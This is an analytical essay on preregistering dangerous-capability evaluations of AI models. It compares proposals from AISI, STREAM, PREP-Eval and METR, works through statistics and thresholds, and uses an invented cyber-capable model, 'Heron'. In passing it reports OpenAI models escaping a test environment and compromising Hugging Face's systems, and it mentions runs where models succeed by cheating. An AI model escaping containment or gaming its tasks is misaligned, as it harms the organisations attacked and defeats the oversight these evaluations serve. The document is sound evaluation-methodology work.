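Naming a primary outcome would limit the evaluator's choice of results within each assessment. For Heron, the model in the invented example, "cyber capability" would be as loose an outcome as "depression" is in a clinical trial. "At least two successes in ten attempts on any held-out network, with 20 million tokens per attempt" would leave much less room for choice. The register would also have to keep every earlier version of the entry. Otherwise the evaluator could raise the requirement from one success to two after the tests and cite a plan that matched the report.

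If registration works, it should reduce the share of positive results in medicine but increase reports of danger from AI assessments where developers gain from low scores.

Medical registration also relies on the drug staying the same throughout a trial. AI testing often lacks this condition, because a developer may update a model between the registration and the final test. Even adaptive trials, which researchers can alter according to rules set in advance, usually test a fixed treatment.

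Large trials also run for years. One of the diabetes trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample began in 2000 and reported in 2008, which left plenty of time for researchers to write a plan and for others to read it. Heron's evaluator had three weeks. Blanco and colleagues found that late registrations typically came 193 days after a trial started. The same delay would put registration months after Heron's release, and a one-year deadline for results would fall later still.

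A drug trial's protocol is normally safe to publish, and the journal editors required registers that anyone could search for free. But a full plan for testing a model's knowledge of pathogens could help an attacker, and published test items could end up in a later model's training data. Medicine has only limited precedents for secrecy, such as the certificates that let sponsors of unapproved products post their results late.

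## What the proposals ask AI evaluators to declare

The medical journal editors gave researchers 20 fields to complete before a trial began. AI evaluators have no agreed form, but government institutes, research organisations and academics have made several proposals since 2024. The proposals differ in how much an evaluator should specify before testing, how firm that requirement is, and who can read the plan.

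### A plan written before the model arrives

In 2024 AISI described how it preregisters its own tests. Staff document the experiments and draft the report of the results, then revise both until the institute approves them. Only then does AISI start setting up the model it is about to test. The plan has four parts:

- the background, including earlier research and the risk models, which trace how an ability could lead to real harm
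- the methodology, meaning the tasks, the baselines for comparison, the scoring, the analysis and the presentation of results
- the elicitation protocols, which guide how staff will try out prompts, tools and jailbreaks (ways round a model's safeguards) once they have access
- the overall form of the results, including the "headline statements to be expected"

Drafting a report before there are any results makes staff agree on which figures it will show and what kind of claim they could support. Before it knew which looked more reassuring, Heron's evaluator would have had to choose whether to lead with the total across all forty attempts or the best result on any one network.

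AISI leaves "final prompts, setup, hyperparameters" out of the plan. (Hyperparameters are settings such as randomness.) Presumably it has little choice, since staff can find the best prompts for a model only by trying them on it. The plan instead fixes how they will search. "Setup" is a broad word, though, so it is unclear whether Heron's limit of 20 million tokens would count as methodology, which the plan fixes, or as a setting that engineers can adjust later. If it is a setting, a plan like AISI's would leave open the choice that decided Heron's result.

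AISI adopted the practice mainly to cope with short testing windows. Its stated aims are to agree on what the report will look like, to reduce work and uncertainty during testing, and to give research directors and outside advisers time to check the design. None of these aims is to prove anything to the public. AISI's account does not mention a public register or a list of deviations, so readers of the final report would have to trust that AISI wrote the plan before testing and followed it. AISI also wrote that evaluators and companies still had to work out how much to share so that others could trust the results without learning the full testing method. It presented this account as a description of its own practice, not a recommendation.

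### Disclosing when a threshold was set

Developers usually publish their test results in a model report, also called a system card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for the parts of these reports that cover chemical and biological question sets. The standard has 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. A report earns one point, half a point or nothing on each. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a report on a badly flawed test can still earn full marks if it gives readers enough detail to see the flaws.

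Two of the criteria relate directly to preregistration. One covers how to interpret the score on each test. To earn half a point, the developer must state whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the ability tested. To earn the full point, it must also give the score ranges that would count as such evidence and state whether it defined them before or after running the test.

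McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a made-up test of laboratory troubleshooting. The developer registers that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level ability, because science undergraduates score 60% and multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. For the same reasons, a score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the ability, and the developer would have to test further.

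The other criterion covers the report's overall conclusion. At a minimum, the developer must state what evidence would have changed its mind. To earn the full point, it must also disclose whether it preregistered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the worked example, a developer tells AISI and its US counterpart before testing that it will move the model to a higher risk tier if at least three of five conditions hold. One condition is that the model beats the average human expert on two or more question sets, and another is that it improves novices' performance by at least 30 percentage points. The two institutes could later compare the published conclusion with the conditions they received.

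STREAM asks developers whether they chose their score ranges before or after the test, but it does not require preregistration. Under its current criteria, a developer that admits to choosing them afterwards earns as much credit as one that registered them. McCaslin and colleagues argue that preregistration should become standard practice because it would make it harder for developers to change their standards after seeing the results. But they also wanted to avoid giving company safety teams significantly more work than a rigorous test already involves. Answering STREAM's question takes one sentence, and a developer that chose its ranges afterwards would have to admit it, leave the answer out and lose credit, or lie. The criterion relies on the developer's word, since it does not require anyone else to hold a dated copy of the ranges.

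Developers report nearly everything else after the evaluation. For full credit, they must identify the model version and, if they tested only an earlier one, estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released model. They must also describe the elicitation in detail, including the maximum number of tokens, and give the number of runs. McCaslin and colleagues expect that others could extend STREAM to cybersecurity fairly easily. An extended version would settle one of the regulator's two questions about Heron, because the evaluator would have to state whether it set the two-success requirement before or after it saw a success. It would not settle the other, because the evaluator would have to report the limits of 20 million and 60 million tokens but not when it chose either.

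### Brief recommendations and government drafts

Several documents support preregistration, or at least early planning, in much less detail. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers question sets and human uplift trials for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, and arranges its advice by stage, from design to documentation. It is written partly for companies whose models fall under the European Union's rules on systemic risk. According to *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026), the RAND checklist recommends preregistration "as a gold standard" at the design stage. McCaslin and colleagues say the checklist includes preregistration of the analysis, along with details of the prompting techniques and computing budgets. Although it is only advice, it endorses preregistration more firmly than STREAM's disclosure rule does.

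*PREP-Eval*, by Carro and colleagues, criticizes RAND, STREAM and AISI for giving few details of how to carry out preregistration. Patricia Paskov, the lead author of the RAND suggestions, also co-wrote *PREP-Eval*.

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses AISI's US counterpart, released AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance on automated question sets and agent tasks. NIST's announcement of the draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, lists three groups of practices: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. An evaluator who followed them in order would choose the benchmarks before seeing any results, but the announcement does not mention making a dated record of that choice.

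Comments on the draft closed on March 31. Four months later, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), written for outside evaluators who are new to running existing automated tests, still linked to the initial version. NIST appears not to have issued a final one since. It has moved on to other kinds of test, and on November 24 it opened comments on a separate draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.)

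*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes that red teams preregister the categories of harm, the sampling strategy, the decision criteria and the "target detectable rates". A target detectable rate is the lowest rate of harmful behaviour that the test is meant to detect, and it determines how many attempts an evaluator needs.

Heron's results show why the registered target matters. On three networks, Heron failed all ten attempts. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten straight failures is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%, so by the usual 95% standard, ten failures rule out only success rates above about 26%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take 299 straight failures, so an evaluator that had registered 1% as its target could not have presented ten as enough.

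However, this proposal calls for registration "before deployment decisions are made", not before testing. Read literally, this wording would allow an evaluator to finish the tests, choose criteria that suit the results and register them the day before the developer decides on release. The paper also accepts that no change of method removes a conflict of interest, so it proposes that independent evaluators judge whether a test's design can support the claims a developer makes from it.

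Evaluation Cards, a format for documenting AI evaluations, mentions hashes of a non-public preregistration, according to *prml tamper evident pre commitment for ai evaluation claims*, a project page on the funding site Manifund. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a document, which lets an evaluator keep a plan secret and later prove that it has not changed. The page also reports that the format's preregistration field was empty for all 635 benchmarks checked. Its author is promoting a tool for making such hashes, and so has an interest in showing demand for them.

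### PREP-Eval's six phases

*PREP-Eval* is the most detailed of the proposals. Carro and colleagues modelled it on a procedure for data-mining projects that a group of companies developed in the late 1990s. They intend it for any AI evaluation, and expect it to help small and medium-sized teams most. Heron's evaluator would have followed these phases:

1. Goals and objectives. The evaluator writes down why it is testing Heron, which is to settle who may use the advanced functions. Separately, it states what it will measure, such as how often Heron takes control of a defended network. It also lists its resources and constraints, and what could go wrong.
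2. Evaluation design. It compares the available methods, justifies the one it selects and specifies the analysis.
3. Project plan. It sets out a timeline and the expected outputs, and circulates the plan for comment. At step 3.2 it submits the plan to a repository that records the date.
4. Data collection. It runs pilot tests, fixes any problems and documents the changes before it collects the full data.
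5. Data analysis. It looks through the data, carries out the planned analysis and checks how robust the findings are.
6. Conclusions and review. It draws its conclusions and decides on next steps. At step 6.4 it submits a final report that explains every deviation from the registered plan.

Carro and colleagues treat the two submissions, at steps 3.2 and 6.4, as the desirable minimum. A team that works in short cycles can also keep a public history of every version in between. The registration may be public or private, and the evaluator may share it only with a review board or a secure third party if the content requires it.

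The proposals also suggest a partial remedy for plans that evaluators register only after testing. If the plan is public or goes to a reviewer, other people can ask for changes. An evaluator that has already collected the data cannot make even a small required change without running the tests again. The remedy works only if a reviewer can insist on changes, and depositing a plan in a repository does not provide such a reviewer.

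Step 5.1 leaves a gap because it lets the evaluator explore the data and "adjust the analysis plan" before carrying out the planned analysis. Heron's evaluator could notice the single success on the fourth network and then raise the requirement from one success to two. It would have to disclose the change at step 6.4, but this safeguard works only if the final report is honest and someone compares it with the original plan. Leading medical journals often failed to make that comparison.

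A larger omission for dangerous capability assessments is how to use the results in deciding whether to deploy a model. Carro and colleagues leave this out deliberately because the answer depends on the setting. A 1% error rate may be acceptable in software that sorts images but catastrophic in a self-driving car. An evaluator could therefore complete all six phases without recording what the developer will do if Heron succeeds twice.

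The authors think the protocol may be counterproductive under very short timelines, in purely exploratory work, and in routine tests whose methods and decision criteria are already standard. They doubt that it can cover everything a large laboratory does to evaluate a frontier model. It also fits human uplift trials less well, since those measure people's performance as well as the model's. They consider it most valuable where results have to serve as evidence, such as in audits and high-stakes decisions.

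Heron's assessment fits both descriptions, since the evaluator has three weeks to test a frontier model and a regulator will rely on the result. AISI's experience suggests that the short timeline is less of an obstacle than it seems, because AISI preregisters to save time during testing and designs its tests before it receives the model. Even its quickest automated tests take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, so an evaluator who began phase 1 on the day the model arrived could use up much of the testing window on planning. The objection therefore applies mainly to plans that evaluators write after the model arrives.

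Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to six cases, including a customer service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems. The closest to a dangerous capability assessment is a search for prompts that make GPT-3, a model from 2020, state falsehoods. Five of the cases rework evaluations that other researchers had published, and the other is hypothetical. The cases show how to fill in the documents, but cannot show whether an evaluator under commercial pressure would keep to the plan.

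### Four of the proposals compared

| Item | AISI | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* | Carro and colleagues (PREP-Eval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Account of its own practice | Scored disclosure after testing | Proposed reform | Proposed protocol |
| Tasks | Fixed in advance | Reported afterwards | Harm categories and sampling strategy fixed | Methods chosen and justified in advance |
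| Model version | Not listed | Reported afterwards | Not listed | System under test named in advance |
| Elicitation | Guidelines fixed; final prompts and settings left open | Reported afterwards, with token limits | Not listed | No separate step |
| Threshold | Long-term aim | Score ranges, and whether they came before or after the test | Decision criteria and target detectable rates fixed | Success criteria for the evaluation; no deployment rule |
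| Analysis | Fixed in advance | Statistics and number of runs reported afterwards | Not listed separately | Fixed in advance; adjustable at step 5.1 |
| Deviations | Not listed | Acknowledge any changed interpretation | Not listed | Explained in the final report |
| Who may read the plan | Staff and outside advisers | The public or a credible third party, if a plan exists | The public | The public, or selected reviewers |

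None of the four clearly requires an evaluator to fix a token limit before testing, although that limit decided Heron's result. Vaccaro's template does, but it also requires fixing the exact prompts, which AISI avoids. Evaluators could fix the token limit without fixing the prompts, because they can set the limit before they have access to the model.

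## Fixing tasks, thresholds and decision rules

A capability threshold usually describes a harm in words, such as taking control of a defended company network without human help. Before an evaluator can preregister a test for the threshold, someone has to decide which tasks will stand in for the harm, how to score them, which score counts as crossing the threshold and what the developer will then do.

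### From a threat to a registered rule

METR, formerly ARC Evals, published an example of most of this chain in March 2024. Its protocol covers AI systems that could carry out harmful work from start to finish without relying on people. METR built a set of computer tasks and grouped them into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and each level takes four times as long as the one below. At level 6, which runs to 256 hours, the model has to find a weakness in a network, write a worm and turn the network into a botnet.

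The evaluator averages the model's success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a total *L*, and converts that into a horizon in hours, *H* = 4^*L*/60. A model that scores 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on levels 0 to 4, and zero above that, has a total of 3.34 and a horizon of 1.7 hours. The evaluator then adjusts the score for what might change after the test, such as further training. METR's newer time horizon comes from a fitted curve instead of this formula.

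METR did not think it could defend a full set of cut-offs. It offered one very conservative threshold, saying that a model with a time horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in scale. Frontier models have since far exceeded that threshold. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, on the newer measure, was 11.3 hours.

The first step in the chain needs the most outside knowledge. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from a Washington think tank, recommends naming the harmful outcome, the actor, what that actor already has, the bottleneck the model would remove and the obstacles that would remain. For Heron, the chain might look like this:

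| Step | METR's example protocol | A possible entry for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Threat pathway | An AI system completes harmful tasks by itself | A criminal group without skilled hackers takes over company networks |
| Proxy tasks | Computer tasks lasting from one minute to 256 hours | 29 simulated networks, all held out |
| Score | Horizon in hours | Share of networks from which Heron retrieves a planted file |
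| Cut-off | One hour, as a very conservative line | 20% |
| Safety margin | Adjust the score for later training and elicitation | Lower the line to 10% |
| Consequence | Precautions that depend on the score, with no specific recommendation | Only vetted customers get the advanced functions, unless the evaluator can rule out a 10% success rate |

The 20% figure needs a justification. For example, a group that used a model with a 20% success rate to attack ten similar companies would have an 89% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The margin is harder to justify because it depends on how much better an attacker might do than the evaluator. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold scaling buffer mentioned in its policy. It had relied on observation and rough predictions because its techniques could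 not produce confident predictions.

### What current frameworks leave open

Developers now describe some threats in detail but say much less about how they will test for them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-resourced team do work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. According to the footnotes, the team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and "a small number" means something like hundreds. But Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in great detail, in advance, which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It calls instead for a strong argument that the risk is low, and concedes that developers may disagree about what makes an argument good.

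OpenAI's framework has a similar gap, as it does not discuss the details of the capability tests, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

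*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that one of OpenAI's thresholds depends on a "generational improvement" that the company has not defined in measurable terms. It proposes that OpenAI halt when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. That threshold would be easier to check, but it also needs a scoring rule, because the way an evaluator counts cheating can change the horizon more than twentyfold, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

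### Who has to prove what

A decision rule also has to specify what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Heron's original evaluator treated the model as safe unless it succeeded at least twice in ten attempts on at least one network. If Heron's true success rate on a network were 20%, it would fall short of two successes there 38% of the time. The rule requires the evaluator to prove danger, which is difficult with a small test.

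Under METR's rule, if a developer's safety claim requires 95% confidence that a model is below a threshold, and the confidence interval still includes the threshold, the developer must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a similar decision. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. The pause began more than three weeks before OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold.

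Ruling out a capability takes much more evidence than failing to find it. The reasoning that left a 26% success rate possible after Heron's ten straight failures gives a general formula. If a model fails all of *n* independent tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is:

*p*(upper) = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A model with a 10% success rate has a 0.9^*n* chance of failing all *n* tasks. To rule out that rate with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs this chance to be no more than 0.05. It is 0.052 with 28 tasks and 0.047 with 29, so the model must fail 29 out of 29. If it fails 60 out of 60, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is 4.9%. For larger tests the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

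A single success raises the requirement from 29 tasks to 46, and two raise it to 61. But an evaluator who planned 29 tasks and saw one success could not add 17 more and keep the same confidence, because a model with a true success rate of 10% would have a 7.2% chance of passing at one of the two stages, above the intended 5%. METR's protocol therefore requires a correction when the evaluator can stop early. The plan can include the extra stage if it also sets stricter limits for both stages.

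The evaluator can do these calculations before testing. Heron's original plan had four held-out networks. If each counts as one independent task, Heron could have failed on all four and still had a true success rate as high as 53%. Writing down this bound would have shown that no result from the test could support the developer's conclusion.

The bound applies only to the tools and prompts that the evaluator used. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish what a model can do but not the limits of its ability. If the model would succeed with a better scaffold, running more tasks with the old one only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong figure.

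### Related tasks and repeated attempts

Suppose the evaluator runs Heron ten times on each of six networks, and all 60 attempts fail. If Heron's chance of success is the same on every network and each attempt is independent, the upper bound on that chance is 4.9%. But Heron may be able to break into some networks every time and others never. In that case the nine repeats on each network add no information, and the 60 failures count as only six. The upper bound on the share of such networks that Heron can break into is then 39%. The right figure usually lies between the two.

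*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for NIST, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is its performance across the wider set of similar questions. A threshold about company networks concerns generalized accuracy, because attackers will target real networks rather than the evaluator's simulations.

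More attempts at the same questions reduce the uncertainty that comes from a model's inconsistency, but not the uncertainty from sampling only a few questions. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two sets of questions on which models averaged about 83%. Results varied more from question to question on word problems about tables, and more between attempts at the same question on logic problems, so repeats would help more on the logic problems. The summary also notes that two models can differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

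Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. In their tests with 22 language models and three benchmarks, this often gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averages did. It also requires more assumptions, so the evaluator should register the statistical model along with the score. If an AI model fails every task, the results provide little information for these estimates, and the evaluator would do better to use the simple bound and count networks instead of attempts. Even separate tasks may share a software flaw or an author's habits. METR suggests giving less weight to tasks from the same family, so that ten variants of one puzzle do not count as ten separate tasks.

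Attackers can also try repeatedly, so even a small chance of success per attempt adds up. METR still advised against thresholds based on whether a model succeeds once, because the result depends heavily on luck and evaluators could rerun the test until they got the result they wanted. It averaged success rates instead, arguing that most of its tasks were routine steps that an autonomous system would have to complete reliably. For a task such as building a biological weapon, where one success could be enough, METR suggested giving the model about ten times the budget and letting it decide how to divide that among attempts.

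Extrapolating from a few attempts to many is unreliable without a suitable method. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) used five trials per task to estimate measures of repeated success over 60 trials. The simplest calculation was off by 13 to 15 percentage points on average across three datasets. A method that first estimated how success rates were distributed across tasks cut the error to between 1.4 and 6.6 points. However, the simple calculation did better on two of the datasets when the number of attempts being estimated was no larger than the number of trials. The evaluator should therefore register the number of attempts that matters and choose the method accordingly.

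### The rest of the analysis plan

The plan needs one primary score, on which the decision depends. For Heron, the primary score is the share of networks from which it retrieves the planted file. The stages it reaches on the other networks are a secondary measure.

Grading errors can invalidate the calculation above. If an automatic grader misses one in five real successes, a model with a true success rate of 10% will appear to have a rate of 8%, and its chance of appearing to fail all 29 tasks rises from 4.7% to 8.9%. The evaluator can preregister a check of the grader against human judgement, along with the error rate at which it will regrade everything.

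If two of the 29 runs crash and the model fails the other 27, the upper bound on its success rate is 10.5%, so the evaluator can no longer rule out a rate of 10%. Under a cautious rule, the evaluator would replace any run lost to a listed technical fault, and would count the lost run as a success if no replacement is possible.

Under METR's protocol, someone also reads the record of every run that fell short of full marks, to check whether a broken task or tool caused the failure. Checking only the failures pushes the score up, but METR specified the check in advance, and overestimating a dangerous capability is safer than underestimating it. The plan still needs a rule for runs that succeed by cheating.

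Corrections for multiple comparisons can work against safety. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applied a single conventional correction across its primary tests, to limit the share of false findings, and labelled its secondary tests exploratory. If an evaluator tests for ten dangerous abilities and raises an alarm only after a statistically significant result, a correction raises the evidence needed for each alarm, which makes a real danger easier to miss. If the developer must instead show with 95% confidence that the model is below the threshold for every ability, the evaluator needs no correction. A model above the threshold for any one ability has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all ten.

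### A threshold clarified five days before a launch

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows why the wording needs to be settled early. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold in its policy, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. The new version described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". On April 2 the company specified that this meant doubling the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity.

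Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. According to *Autonomy Threat Models*, a digest of the company's assessment, Anthropic reasoned that a roughly fourfold gain in productivity does not double the rate of progress, because of diminishing returns. It concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. If the threshold were read as a doubling of productivity instead of the rate of progress, a fourfold gain would have been twice the limit.

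Anthropic said that readers had pointed out the ambiguity and that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance. Anthropic's reading fits the original wording better, since that wording refers to AI progress. Anthropic said it made the larger rewrite in February because, if one developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections might set the pace.

Critics questioned whether Anthropic was keeping its earlier promises. Its old policy had included a commitment to pause development, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. *joanv's shortform* asked whether the internal release of Mythos Preview would have violated that policy in spirit, if not in letter. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic also failed to explain on time how the model changed the company's assessment of risk.

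The published policy does not show whether Anthropic already had productivity estimates for Mythos when it clarified the threshold. A rule registered before Anthropic measured productivity would have settled how to interpret the threshold, which baseline to use and how to convert productivity into progress. Anthropic has since shown what such a rule could look like, explaining that if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the rate of progress would make it grow about 81-fold (9 × 9).

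Anthropic could still have made the clarification under registration. It published its reasons and a marked-up copy of the changes, which is more than most researchers did when they switched outcomes in clinical trials. With a registered amendment, it would also have disclosed which results staff had already seen, and it would have reported the verdict under both readings in the final report.

OpenAI also decided to change its framework as a model approached a threshold. On August 18, eleven days after announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, the company said it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the framework needed to better reflect future models and the environments in which they operate.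 Two weeks later, OpenAI still judged Astra by the existing threshold and found that the model had crossed it. Developers could make it a rule to judge the current model under the old wording and apply any new wording only to later models.

### A precise plan with the wrong tasks

Suppose Heron fails on all 29 networks, as the registered rule requires. The criminal group then uses Heron to write convincing messages to a company's help desk, obtains a password and uses it to enter the company's network. The evaluator followed the plan and calculated the bound correctly, but none of the tasks included a help desk.

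*Declare and Justify* states that failure on a proxy task shows that a model is safe only if success on the proxy is necessary for success at the harmful task. The test did not meet this condition. Any unanticipated route to the harm breaks the inference. The Frontier Model Forum describes another way it can break, in which two models may each fail a test of one bottleneck, but an attacker could combine one model's ideas with the other's practical skill.

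A proxy can also exaggerate the danger. Writing a laboratory protocol, for example, may be necessary for doing the work, but it isn't sufficient. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found no significant effect of AI on completing a multistage procedure.

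*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, proposes that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review the justifications. Heron's developer would have to state that attackers have no easier route than the simulated ones. A security specialist would probably object at once, and the evaluator could then add tasks involving staff before testing began.

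Declaring assumptions works less well when no reviewer knows the missing route. *Declare and Justify* accepts that this is a particular problem for AI systems acting by themselves, which may cause harm in ways people would not think of. It proposes that developers halt if they cannot justify their assumptions, and concedes that many cannot be justified well at present. Applied strictly, the proposal could therefore stop much of frontier development, which its supporters may welcome but most developers would not accept. A more modest use is to limit the conclusion, so that the evaluator reports that Heron failed on networks of this kind and leaves the wider claim of safety to the developer.

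Some assumptions can be tested. The Frontier Model Forum suggests calibrating the narrower tests with realistic attack simulations. Heron's evaluator could predict in its registration that any model failing on all 29 networks will also fail in a live exercise against a company's staff. A single model that failed on the networks but succeeded in the exercise would show that the proxy was invalid.

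## Fixing elicitation effort while the search stays adaptive

Engineers usually learn how to get the best out of a model by working with it. They try a prompt, read the logs, notice that the model keeps losing a password it found an hour earlier, and give it a file for notes. They couldn't have planned that fix before the first attempt. If Heron's evaluator registered an exact prompt and scaffold and kept to them, Heron might fail on all 29 networks because it lacked a notes file, and the report would be wrong even though the evaluator had followed the plan. But if the evaluator can change anything at any time, readers can't tell a thorough search from one the evaluator stopped when the score suited the developer.

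### How much the set-up changes the score

AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes how scores on narrow cybersecurity tasks depend on the token budget. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person roughly two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. The tokens a model needs grow roughly in line with the time a person needs, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Thresholds for severe harm usually concern these long tasks.

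Other tests respond much less to a larger token budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on hard mathematics problems, while raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added 0.3 points on medical questions. Letting models resubmit answers to difficult academic questions added 25 points if they were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points if they weren't. A hacker gets that kind of feedback immediately, because an exploit either works or fails, but someone following a laboratory protocol may wait days for it. An evaluator should therefore register what feedback the model will get.

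One might hope that elicitation will matter less as models improve. Starace registered that prediction for scaffolds, and the results contradicted it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with the simplest scaffold on the easier questions and gained the most from more structured ones on the harder questions, so no single scaffold chosen in advance would have shown it at its best. (The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may explain part of the gap.)

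### AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments

AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. AISI's teams had been doing this work inconsistently, and methods that helped on one model or task often failed on another. The protocol is a checklist for researchers, who set a baseline, choose a type of analysis and run a pilot study. They must also guard against data leakage, where information from the test tasks reaches the people or programs tuning the set-up.

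Under the checklist, researchers also look for and fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. They report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat work that failed. AISI also uses these experiments to model attackers with different levels of elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing resources.

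A registration could cite such a checklist instead of listing every step. It would have to name the version, because AISI treats the more intuitive parts as evolving norms that a working group keeps under review.

### Registering the search instead of the prompt

AISI leaves final prompts out of the plans it writes before testing, but an evaluator can still register how it will search for them. This description can be exact when the search is automated. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, preregistered four studies of small language models, using a program called GEPA that has one model propose new prompts for another and keeps those that score better. The plan for the fourth study fixed the starting prompt, the 300 questions available to each search, a limit of 6,000 scored calls and the rule for choosing the winner, but not the winning prompts themselves.

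Human engineers can't follow a procedure that exact, but they can commit to a minimum effort with named methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's framework that lists further training, setups with several cooperating agents, prompt optimisation and added tools. The framework ties effort to the resources of the attackers in its threat models. The assessment gave the framework 75% on this point because it did not state the attackers' assumed resources or how much computing it would use for further training. Heron's evaluator could fill both gaps with numbers, such as 20 engineer-days and 100 million tokens per attempt.

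The engineers also need tasks to practise on. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* suggests a three-way split: two to five items for looking at the model's behaviour by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final set during tuning. If the 29 held-out networks needed to rule out a 10% success rate are 20–30% of the total, Heron's evaluator has to build between 97 and 145 networks. But the guidance calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of tuning items usually matters more, so a dozen practice networks might be enough. The tuning and final sets must also differ in substance. Xu and Chen grouped related questions so that no group was split between sets, and Heron's evaluator could keep all networks with the same planted flaw in the same set.

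A pilot can settle details that nobody could choose sensibly beforehand. Heron's evaluator could spend three days on the practice networks, see from the logs that attempts were hitting the 20-million-token limit mid-attack, and register a higher limit before touching a held-out network. In Xu and Chen's pilot for their fourth study, results varied so much between searches that they planned five searches per condition and agreed to treat any conclusions about the search as indicative. They also added a comparison prompted by the pilot, although under the pilot's rules its results were not supposed to change the hypotheses. They dated and disclosed the change before registering the main study, and kept the pilot's prompts out of that study.

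After registration, the evaluator can make dated amendments that state which results staff have seen. In Xu and Chen's third study, an automatic check for leaked answers halted the first search because a proposed prompt contained the words "Answer: Yes/No". They narrowed the check and recorded the change before trying the selected prompts on any replication or test questions. Starace's plan allowed him to fix prompts with clear defects, but he also switched off the models' reasoning mode, mainly because of its cost, and skipped a planned submission to a held-out test. He disclosed both changes. In a dangerous capability assessment, an amendment that reduces elicitation effort should weaken any reassuring conclusion, even if the evaluator reports the amendment openly.

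The plan also needs a rule for when to stop. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves harder tasks as its budget grows. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* converts the gain from the last doubling of the budget to a gain per tenfold increase and, by convention, calls growth weak if it is below one percentage point. On AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models' scores were still rising faster than that at 50 million tokens, so an evaluator using the convention as a stopping rule would have had to continue. On a small test, a single task can also change the result. With 50 tasks, one extra success in the last doubling is a gain of 2 points, or 6.6 points per tenfold increase, while no extra success counts as a plateau.

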